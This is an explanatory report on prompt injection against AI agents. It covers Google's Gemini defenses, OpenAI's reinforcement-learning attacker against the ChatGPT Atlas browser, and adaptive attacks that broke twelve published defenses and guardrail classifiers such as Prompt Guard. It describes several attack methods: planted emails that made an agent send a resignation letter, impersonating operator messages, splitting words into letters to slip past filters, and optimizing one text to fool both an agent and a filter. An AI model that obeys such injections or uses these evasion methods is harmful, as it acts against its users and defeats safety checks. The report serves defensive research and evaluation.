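In June 2025 Google described the protections it was placing around Gemini 2.5 in its email and office products, so as not to rely on the model's own resistance. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in incoming content. Added reminders keep the model on the user's task, much as the warning did in the tests. The software removes suspicious web addresses because an attacker can use a link to send data out. It also asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.

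The last of these affects how to interpret the test, in which the researchers counted an attack as successful when the model made the tool call. In a product that asks the user before sending, a deceived model would still need the user to approve an email to a stranger. Some users will approve without reading, but the attacker still has to get past both the model and the user. As with OpenAI's competition test, the published rates therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed against the whole product. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind helped to develop, goes further by restricting what an agent can do even after an attacker has hijacked it.

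Google now also searches for new attacks continuously. It keeps a catalog of attack methods gathered through internal and external programs, and uses it to update the defenses in its office products. Both human and automated red teams contribute to the catalog. People are useful because the four search methods all work toward a goal specified in advance, while a person may notice that a new feature has created a different goal worth pursuing.

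### Gemini 4

Google announced two versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the first on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. A month later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described its successor as Google's strongest model and emphasized its ability to carry out long tasks. Prompt injection is more dangerous in long tasks because an agent that works for hours will probably read more outside material than one that summarizes a single email, and it can do more with its tools.

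Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats training as one mitigation among several, alongside others such as runtime safeguards, monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts, and restricted access for trusted users. Its chapter on adversarial robustness covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Google assesses how severe the jailbreaks are and how well the model resists them. These tests aren't comparable with the 2025 results on stolen data.

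*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by the security company PromptArmor, does address prompt injection. It plants attacks in long professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor based the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real systems. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 22.4% against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

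The difference between Flash and the two newer models is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from the type of model, since Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. The difference between Argon and Carbon could easily be chance. PromptArmor gives margins of error of 2.9 and 2.2 percentage points, and the percentages match nine successful attacks on Argon and five on Carbon in 210 runs each.

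These figures are not directly comparable with the 94.6% from 2025, and they don't show that Google has nearly solved the problem. In 2025 the researchers searched for the best injection against one particular model. PromptArmor appears to use static attacks, running the same prepared cases against every model, and Gemini 2.5 also looked much safer when tested with old attacks. The low rates are good evidence that attacks now in circulation seldom work on Gemini 4, which matters to a company choosing an assistant.

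A success rate on prepared attacks doesn't show how much a determined attacker would have to spend. In March, *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) described a public competition in which people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and no model was immune. For Gemini 4, the informative experiment would be to repeat the 2025 searches from the beginning and count the queries. The count would show whether a successful injection still costs less than ten dollars to find or now costs much more, say, thousands.

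## ChatGPT Atlas: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Google's tests of Gemini covered one kind of theft, carried out through a single tool call. An attacker who hijacks an agent in a web browser can do much more, because the agent can use any site where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a browser with such an agent on October 21. ChatGPT was built into the browser, and in agent mode it viewed web pages, clicked and typed as the user would. Two months later, OpenAI said it was continuously attacking this agent with a language model trained for the purpose. The company has since shut down Atlas, but it still uses the method on newer models and has published measurements for them that it never published for Atlas.

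### Attacks in the first days

Outsiders began attacking Atlas as soon as it came out. Two days after the launch, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) described a web page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard when the agent clicked them. A user who later pasted the link could land on a fake login page. Other researchers manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. By the end of October, *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Babu, 2025) had also reported attacks that tainted ChatGPT's memory, as well as "cloaking", in which a website shows AI agents a different page from the one people see.

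Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had said at launch that the company had red-teamed Atlas extensively and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem and said adversaries would spend a lot of time and money trying to exploit it. The programmer Simon Willison was not reassured and wanted a detailed explanation of the defenses. The main defense seemed to him to be expecting users to watch the agent constantly.

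### The attacker and its simulator

OpenAI partly explained this in December. Its attacker is a language model that gets a malicious goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank payment, and writes an injection to achieve it. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text during a user's task. The simulator returns everything the agent did, along with its full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. The attacker can then see where the agent treated the text as suspicious or stopped following it, revise the draft and run the simulation again. It repeats this several times before submitting a final version.

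OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning mainly because the attacks it had to find can take many steps, with success known only at the end. A bank payment, for example, might take the agent 50 clicks before it is clear whether the money moved. Earlier automated red teaming mostly looked for simpler failures, such as a model printing a particular phrase or making one wrong tool call. Beam search, one of Google's methods for attacking Gemini, works well on those targets because each small change to the text makes the phrase or the call measurably more or less likely.

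Reinforcement learning can use that late, yes-or-no result. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, but in the simplest version the attacker's parameters change in the direction

E[ *R*(*t*) ∇ log *π*(*t*) ]

Here *t* is an injection, *π*(*t*) is the probability that the attacker writes it, and *R*(*t*) is 1 if the agent completes the malicious task and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the attacker's parameters that would most quickly make *t* more likely. When averaged over many injections, the formula makes the successful ones more likely. It doesn't require knowing which word or click made an attack succeed, or scoring half-finished attacks.

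But successes may be rare. If an injection has an 80% chance of keeping the agent following the attacker's plan at each of 20 steps, it will succeed only about 1% of the time, and under this formula the attacker will learn nothing from the other 99% of simulations. When the attacker can read the agent's reasoning and revise its injection within a single attempt, more attempts succeed, which gives it more to learn from. According to OpenAI, the trained attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

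### From a planted email to a new model

OpenAI illustrated the loop with one of the attacker's findings. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent opens the planted email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

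Developers respond to a finding like this in two ways. They give the agent more adversarial training, focused on attacks that currently succeed. They also study the record of the attack for weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring, the model's safety instructions or the surrounding software. In December, OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks found by its automated red team by shipping a retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthening the safeguards around it. The company can respond in the same way to techniques it sees criminals using.

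Tech Digest reported that the updated safeguards detected and blocked the resignation attack. This retested the safeguards against a known attack. Gemini 2.5 also did well against known attacks before a new search defeated it. OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the update, and a spokesperson would not say whether successful injections had measurably declined.

Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether the update stopped one family of emails or made the agent harder to hijack in general. OpenAI also didn't say how many simulations the attacker needed per finding, or how many days its "rapid response loop" took to get from a discovery to a fix. The December account is good evidence that the loop finds serious failures and leads to changes in the product, but very weak evidence about how much harder those changes make an attack.

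### OpenAI's advantages over outsiders

OpenAI hopes to find attacks before criminals do because it has access to its models' internals, knows its own defenses and has far more computing power than most attackers.

The first advantage is probably substantial. In a later experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that could test a draft and revise it after studying the target's response with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. It received information that outsiders lack as well as the target's actions, which they can see, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

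Knowing the defenses helps OpenAI aim its search. But OpenAI, like Google, sets its attacker's goals in advance, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that their attacker misses. Outside researchers can also find the same attacks. At about the same time as OpenAI, another research group independently discovered one of the best techniques that OpenAI's automated attackers found, which is to write text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning.

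OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to one GPU running for about 80 years. Few criminals could match that, but a criminal needs only one attack that still works, whereas OpenAI has to find and fix nearly every practical one. If OpenAI blocks 99 attacks out of 100, an outsider who searches the same way will have a much harder time finding the last one, but an outsider who searches differently may find it quickly. The loop therefore raises attacker cost most when OpenAI's attacker finds the attacks that outsiders would have found next.

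OpenAI also expects its attacker to improve automatically as language models improve, but other people's attackers will improve too. When Wallace and colleagues had the ordinary GPT-5.5 write injections without access to the target, it did about as well as human red teamers, and much better when it could test its drafts. A general-purpose model now has part of the skill, although OpenAI keeps its specially trained attackers private and GPT-5.5's own safeguards may hinder a criminal who tries to use it this way.

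OpenAI can see its whole user base, an advantage that outsiders can't copy. Willison liked this part of the plan because a company that spots a new attack on one user can block it for everyone, so each attack should work only briefly. He added that this doesn't help the people hit first.

### The advice left to users

OpenAI advised Atlas users to run the agent in logged-out mode, where it has no access to their accounts, unless the task requires an account. It also advised them to read confirmation requests carefully before approving a purchase or an email, and to give the agent narrow tasks, because a request to review the inbox and "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for a planted instruction to be mistaken for part of the task.

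Logged-out mode gives the strongest protection because a hijacked agent can't send email from an account it isn't logged in to. It also rules out many of the tasks that make an agent useful, including the out-of-office reply. Narrow tasks don't help much when the agent still has to read untrusted material, and the request in OpenAI's own example was already narrow. The product was also moving toward longer jobs, which can expose the agent to more injections. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for February 2026 say the company had made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails.

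Confirmations depend partly on the model, at least in OpenAI's later agents. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, developers write a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and the model is trained to follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 98% on confirmations for financial transactions, 99% on those for high-stakes messages and 93% on others. OpenAI gives no separate figure for a model that an injection has already misled, for instance into thinking that the user has agreed. OpenAI's account of the resignation letter doesn't mention a confirmation request, although sending email was supposed to trigger one.

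Some security researchers doubted that either the loop or the advice dealt with the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't settle what an agent may do or whose instructions it should follow. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, made a related point about AI browsers in general. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across all of a user's sites can carry data between them. Trail of Bits recommended extending the isolation between websites to agents. Retraining the model can make it less likely to carry data between sites, but doesn't remove its ability to do so.

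### The end of Atlas

Outsiders were still getting past Atlas's defenses six months after OpenAI described its loop. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers to leak login details by telling them they were playing a game with its own rules. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Atlas among them. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools tested leaked data and that most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June. On August 7, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had fooled Atlas and other browsers.

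These demonstrations show that fairly simple attacks still existed. The accounts describe only successful attempts, so they don't show how common such attacks were or how much harder they had become to find since October. OpenAI's attacker may already have found the game trick, in which case the delay was in fixing it.

By then OpenAI was closing Atlas. It announced on July 9 that the browser would stop working on August 9, and moved users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the decision to a wider effort to cut side projects, and Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* noted that the company had been planning to merge the products since March. Neither article gave security as a reason. The closure means that nobody can now measure what the December update achieved.

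### Measured resistance in later models

OpenAI continued the work with GPT-Red, the attacker it trained through self-play. In some of the training, which resembled attacks on Atlas, the target saw screenshots of a web page and GPT-Red could change only one part of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment. GPT-Red had less training on images than on text, so OpenAI's results are less informative about attacks that an agent sees in screenshots than about attacks it reads as text.

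In August 2026, OpenAI published attack success rates, which the Atlas announcement had lacked. GPT-Red's prompt injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate was 0.05% for what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, in which the user, rather than a planted document, tries to override the developer's instructions.

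By then, another OpenAI test was no longer useful. It measured resistance to known injections in connected services such as email, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect score for that month's update to the model. The much older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, even though GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the test in September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has results from two tests of the next model, one internal and one run with the security company Gray Swan.

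| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's prompt injections | Successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first row shows an 18-fold improvement. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of succeeding against Sol and about 330 against Astra. But these figures are based on averages over easy and hard cases, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same GPT-Red approach used in the test. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside OpenAI, was about threefold. The two tests count success differently, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret, but the Gray Swan test is the better guide to how Astra would do against unfamiliar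 attackers. Even that result may overstate Astra's resistance, since the attacks were static.

The Astra card also reports a test of how much confirmations help in workplace tasks designed to tempt an agent into mistakes, most of which need no attacker. With the confirmation policy, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

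Anthropic has published more about how much repeated attempts help an attacker. VentureBeat compared three developers in early 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported injection success rates for one to 200 attempts, with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's Astra card now gives results for one, ten and 15 attempts, but 15 is few for a determined attacker.

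## Twelve published defenses retested by attackers who adapt

Fifteen attempts is few, but many published defenses have never faced a persistent attacker. Their developers tested them on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections and reported that almost none succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 such defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and they later published the study at USENIX Security 2026.

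### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they come to working, selects the best, and updates its approach. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would make the attacker's desired output more likely. The estimates are often wrong because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. The researchers considered these attacks unreliable and used them on only one defense.

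In the reinforcement learning version, a language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, making five attempts per session. It runs 32 sessions for each test case and learns from the scores. The researchers also gave it the part of each paper that explained how the defense worked.

The search version builds new attacks by rewriting its strongest earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight at a time, and another model helps score them from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail wouldn't show which failed attacks were worth developing. The program keeps strong candidates of different lengths and styles so that one type doesn't crowd out the rest, and it stops if no attack has succeeded after 800 queries.

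The fourth version was a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for simulated agents, watched how the agents reasoned and acted, and revised their text. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was in place.

### How the defenses failed

Three of the defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting, which Google had also tried on Gemini, marks which text comes from outside. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both assume that an injection distracts the model from the user's task. One common kind of successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to take before it could complete the task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), a defense against jailbreaks, adds text that an algorithm has tuned to block known attacks. The reinforcement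 learning attack beat it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack beat it in 96%.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other two teach the model to treat outside text as information and never as instructions. Attacks developed with reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case, often by imitating messages from the system's operator. The StruQ test was fairly easy for the attacker, who only had to make the model print a set phrase. MetaSecAlign was tested on the harder task of protecting an agent with tools, and search-based attacks succeeded in 96% of cases. Years earlier, image classifiers trained on fixed attacks had failed in the same way, but some trained on attacks generated during training had not.

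PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are guardrail classifiers. The search program had access to their verdicts and confidence scores, so it could keep rewording an injection until it passed. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office notices, such as a reminder that company policy requires staff to log a change. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine notices.

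An attacker facing a filter has to fool two models with one text. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already expressed this as a search for the text *t* that minimizes

*α* *L*ₐ(*t*) + (1 − *α*) *L*_f(*t*)

Here *L*ₐ is low when the agent is likely to obey the injection, *L*_f is low when the filter is likely to pass it, and *α* sets the balance between the two. When the agent and the filter tokenized text differently, the software alternated between the two goals. One trained detector that had caught 61% of ordinary injections caught only 1% of the new ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at another.

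Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses, with success rates above 50% for each. They used 100 test cases and two small models, and assumed that the attacker could see the internals of both the agent and the defense. The later study is more worrying because most of its attacks needed no access to the agent's internals and worked on much stronger models.

The last two defenses rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If an instruction in the text distracts the model from repeating the key, the software raises an alarm. The attacker found wording that changed the assistant's task, for instance from judging the sentiment of a message to detecting spam, but didn't stop the detector from repeating the key. The assistant then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy,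 about as well as it would have without the defense.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarizing the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection rather than the user. A search attack that used no information about how MELON works succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. With that information, the search produced injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

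### The results side by side

The table covers the eight defenses that the researchers tested on AgentDojo, using 80 of its cases. All the rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last two, which compare MetaSecAlign with Llama-3.3-70B, the model its developers started from. The median number of queries covers only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
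|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| None (Llama-3.3-70B) | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% as first reported, 5% in the retest | 96% | 37 | 73% |

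PIGuard is a partial exception at 71%, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would stay as robust if someone reduced its false alarms to an acceptable number.

Some of the defenses did little against even the fixed attack. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to 28%. The study also reports a 1% rate with Spotlighting, but on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. A low success rate can therefore reflect the model more than the defense added to it.

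### People against the search program

The contestants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defense. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario, while the program got one run of up to 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. So a skilled individual did about as well as the program, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety. Companies face a similar crowd when they release a product.

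### Whether the defenses raised attacker cost

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ample computing power, and wrote that their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". Security researchers normally make this assumption because they want to know whether a system is sound regardless of its attackers' resources. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure by this standard, but by Microsoft's economic standard it might be good enough for an account that holds nothing worth a day of computing.

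The study therefore shows that attackers can beat all 12 defenses, but some defenses still make attacks take more queries. The counts in the table roughly indicate how many more. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the median only from 13 queries to 14. The filters and MELON raised it to between 20 and 46, and attacks on MetaSecAlign took 37, compared with 14 on the original Llama. The true increases are somewhat larger because the medians leave out failed searches, but a few dozen queries is still a small obstacle for an automated attack.

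The contest is less informative about how much work a defense adds for attackers. With MELON, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would mean much more work. But the share rose slightly on GPT-5 with little reasoning, and with PromptGuard it more than doubled on several models. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the differences probably have more to do with who submitted what. Some contestants were experts, and others may have submitted spam.

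Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A filter can be worthwhile for that even if an expert can bypass it in an afternoon, but halving the number of tasks an assistant completes is a large loss of usefulness for such limited protection.

### Why fixed tests mislead

Without any added defense, GPT-5 Mini withstood the fixed attack every time, but adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. Collections of old attacks are small and public, so developers can design or train a defense around them, deliberately or not. In most of machine learning, a system that has partly memorized its test may still be useful on similar data, but an attacker will look for whatever the test left out.

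*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured what an attacker gains by responding to failures. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or accept a rejected paper. In the first round, 0% of attacks succeeded against Claude and GPT-5.4, and 1% succeeded against Gemini. When the attacker had up to 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising when the rounds ran out.

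Extra attempts alone could explain such a rise, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same limit of 15 attempts but no such record won none. In these scenarios, at least, the attacker succeeded because it could learn from its failures.

The defender normally started each round with no memory of the previous ones. In another control, letting it remember them cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. A real attacker may be able to avoid this by opening a new session each time.

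Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% against the other two. A new model can therefore look robust against attacks collected from older models simply because nobody wrote them for it. The agents in these scenarios had no tools, and most pairings of models had only five contests per scenario, so the results are better evidence about attackers in general than about which model is safest.

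Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a similar barrier between models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Injections developed on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5, but when the search targeted GPT-5 directly, at least one of four attempts hijacked it in 30% of cases. Attackers who can't practice on their target are at a disadvantage, though anyone can practice on a public assistant.

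He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, independently retested seven of the same defenses on the small model Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

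He and colleagues argue that the defenses share a deeper fault: they judge whether a text looks or acts like an injection, and an attacker can keep changing the text's appearance while asking for the same thing. Their own defense, RETA, trains an agent to check each action against the user's request, which the attacker can't change. Each of six adaptive attacks hijacked that agent in fewer than 10% of cases.

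### A reply from the developers of MetaSecAlign

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped develop StruQ and MetaSecAlign, accepted that adaptive attacks had beaten MetaSecAlign and built a replacement. They worked with Chawin Sitawarin, who had also helped develop StruQ and had run the search attacks in the 12-defense study. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) attributes MetaSecAlign's failure to weak training attacks and a flaw in the training objective.

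MetaSecAlign's training in effect maximizes

reward − *β* *D*( *π*(· | injected) ‖ *π*₀(· | injected) )

Training rewards secure answers. *D* measures how far the answers of the model in training, *π*, have moved from those of the original model, *π*₀, when both read a text containing an injection, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general ability. But the original model follows injected instructions, so a model kept close to it remains partly insecure.

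SecPO changes the second half of the penalty:

*D*( *π*(· | injected) ‖ *π*₀(· | clean) )

The new model now has to answer a text containing an injection as the original model would have answered the clean version. The developers have the clean version because they insert the injections themselves. They also replaced the weak training attacks with stronger ones optimized against a model during its training.

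The search attack from the 12-defense study hijacked a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecPO in 8.8% of the same 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The rate was 78.8% for the same model trained with MetaSecAlign's method and 81.3% with no defensive training. The SecPO version was still about as good at ordinary tasks.

Chen and colleagues also measured cost, which the earlier study had left out. The mean price of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the mean number of queries rose from 109 to 227. These averages exclude failed searches. If every failed search used all 800 tries, the attacker needed roughly 300 queries per success before and about 8,600 after. The estimate of 8,600 is based on only seven successes, but it better reflects the burden on an attacker who can't tell in advance which cases will work.

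The seven attacks that still succeeded often presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task, the same approach that had beaten Prompt Sandwiching. SecPO also depends on software to label untrusted text correctly, and its developers tested it with the model's reasoning turned off.

### Surviving one adaptive attack

Two months before SecPO, several of the same researchers had reported success with another defense. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) used PISmith to train an attacker against each model. It succeeded in 9.0% of cases against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. When Chen and colleagues tried the search attack on SecOPD, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases. Because results can differ this much between adaptive attackers, a developer needs to try several kinds before calling a defense robust.

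An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another trained defense, describes running PISmith against it and other models. In most cases the attacker never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Defenses that don't rely on a model's judgment may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret that the developer can specify in advance, but a check that recognizes an email the user didn't want to send is harder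 to write. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because most of their test attacks could not have worked against those designs.

Google DeepMind has since run an experiment much like its 2025 one, searching for attacks on Gemini 4 and counting the queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to get the target to make a tool call unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, another copy of Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 queries and in 66 after the full 320. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only one.

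Most of the tool calls were harmless, so the target's ability to recognize harmful ones gave it little protection. Google had also switched off the defenses outside the model. The results therefore show how well Argon itself separates instructions from data.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Argon resisted weaker Gemini models in every scenario for 150 queries, and it resisted three open-weight models in about 97% or more of scenarios. The attacking copy of Argon also ran without safety classifiers, an advantage that outsiders don't have. Chen and colleagues found that recent Gemini, GPT and Claude models refuse to help build such attacks, while several open-weight models will help. For now, an outsider would have trouble reproducing Google's strongest attack, but that could change as open models improve.

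## Guardrail classifiers bypassed soon after release

Four of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were guardrail classifiers, which companies sell or give away as standalone products. A developer can put one in front of any model without retraining the model. Outsiders have bypassed several of these classifiers within a week of release.

### Scores and thresholds

A guardrail classifier scores how likely a text is to be an attack. The developer sets a threshold, and the software blocks or flags anything that scores above it. An input filter checks requests and documents before they reach the main model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user.

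Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M (2024) is a typical input filter. Its core has 86 million parameters, so it can run before every call to the main model without special hardware. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time and labels the text as harmless, a jailbreak or an injection. Other products have a general-purpose language model judge text against a written policy.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. In one of Meta's tests on unfamiliar data, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. In a later test on different data, Meta set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, and the same filter caught 21.2% of attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters on several commercial platforms and found that strict filters often blocked harmless requests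 to review code, while some attacks that used role-play or indirect requests got through.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests, and the filter flags 9,999 of the harmless ones, or about 100 for each attack. The share of flagged requests that really are attacks is

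*rπ* / ( *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*) )

where *π* is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* is the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* is the false alarm rate. If the filter catches 97.5% of attacks, only about 1% of its flags are correct. Catching every attack would hardly change that, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the flags correct. So would a rise in attacks to one request in 100, which means that the same filter can be useful on a heavily attacked service and a nuisance on a quiet one.

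Meta advises developers to split long documents into segments and scan each one, so longer documents are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If every segment of a harmless 20-segment report had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag the report about 18% of the time. Developers therefore have good reason to set a high threshold, which makes the filter easier to evade.

### Two versions of Prompt Guard

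Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M with its Llama 3.1 models on July 23, 2024. Six days later, Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reported that a simple formatting change got 449 of 450 malicious prompts past the filter, which had caught all 450 in their original form. Robust Intelligence found the weakness by comparing the filter with the Microsoft model Meta had built it from. Meta's training had changed how the filter represented suspicious words but barely affected how it represented single letters, so it failed on text that split words into letters. The change worked on nearly any prompt, so anyone who read about it could use it.

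Meta acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix. In March 2025, Mindgard's *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* reported that attackers could still evade the filter. Prompt Guard 2 came out on April 29, 2025, according to LLM Reference's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, nine months after the first report. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* says Meta changed how the filter splits text into tokens to resist this kind of manipulation.

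Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, tested the new filter as part of LlamaFirewall, a security toolkit that Meta had released at the same time. On May 5, six days after the release, Trendyol told Meta that half of its 100 attack texts had succeeded. According to Cyber Security News, some of the texts were in Turkish, and others used altered spellings or invisible characters. Meta closed the report as "informative" by June 3 and paid no bounty. Meta had evaluated the filter in eight languages, but not in Turkish, so its claims for the filter did not cover the Turkish texts.

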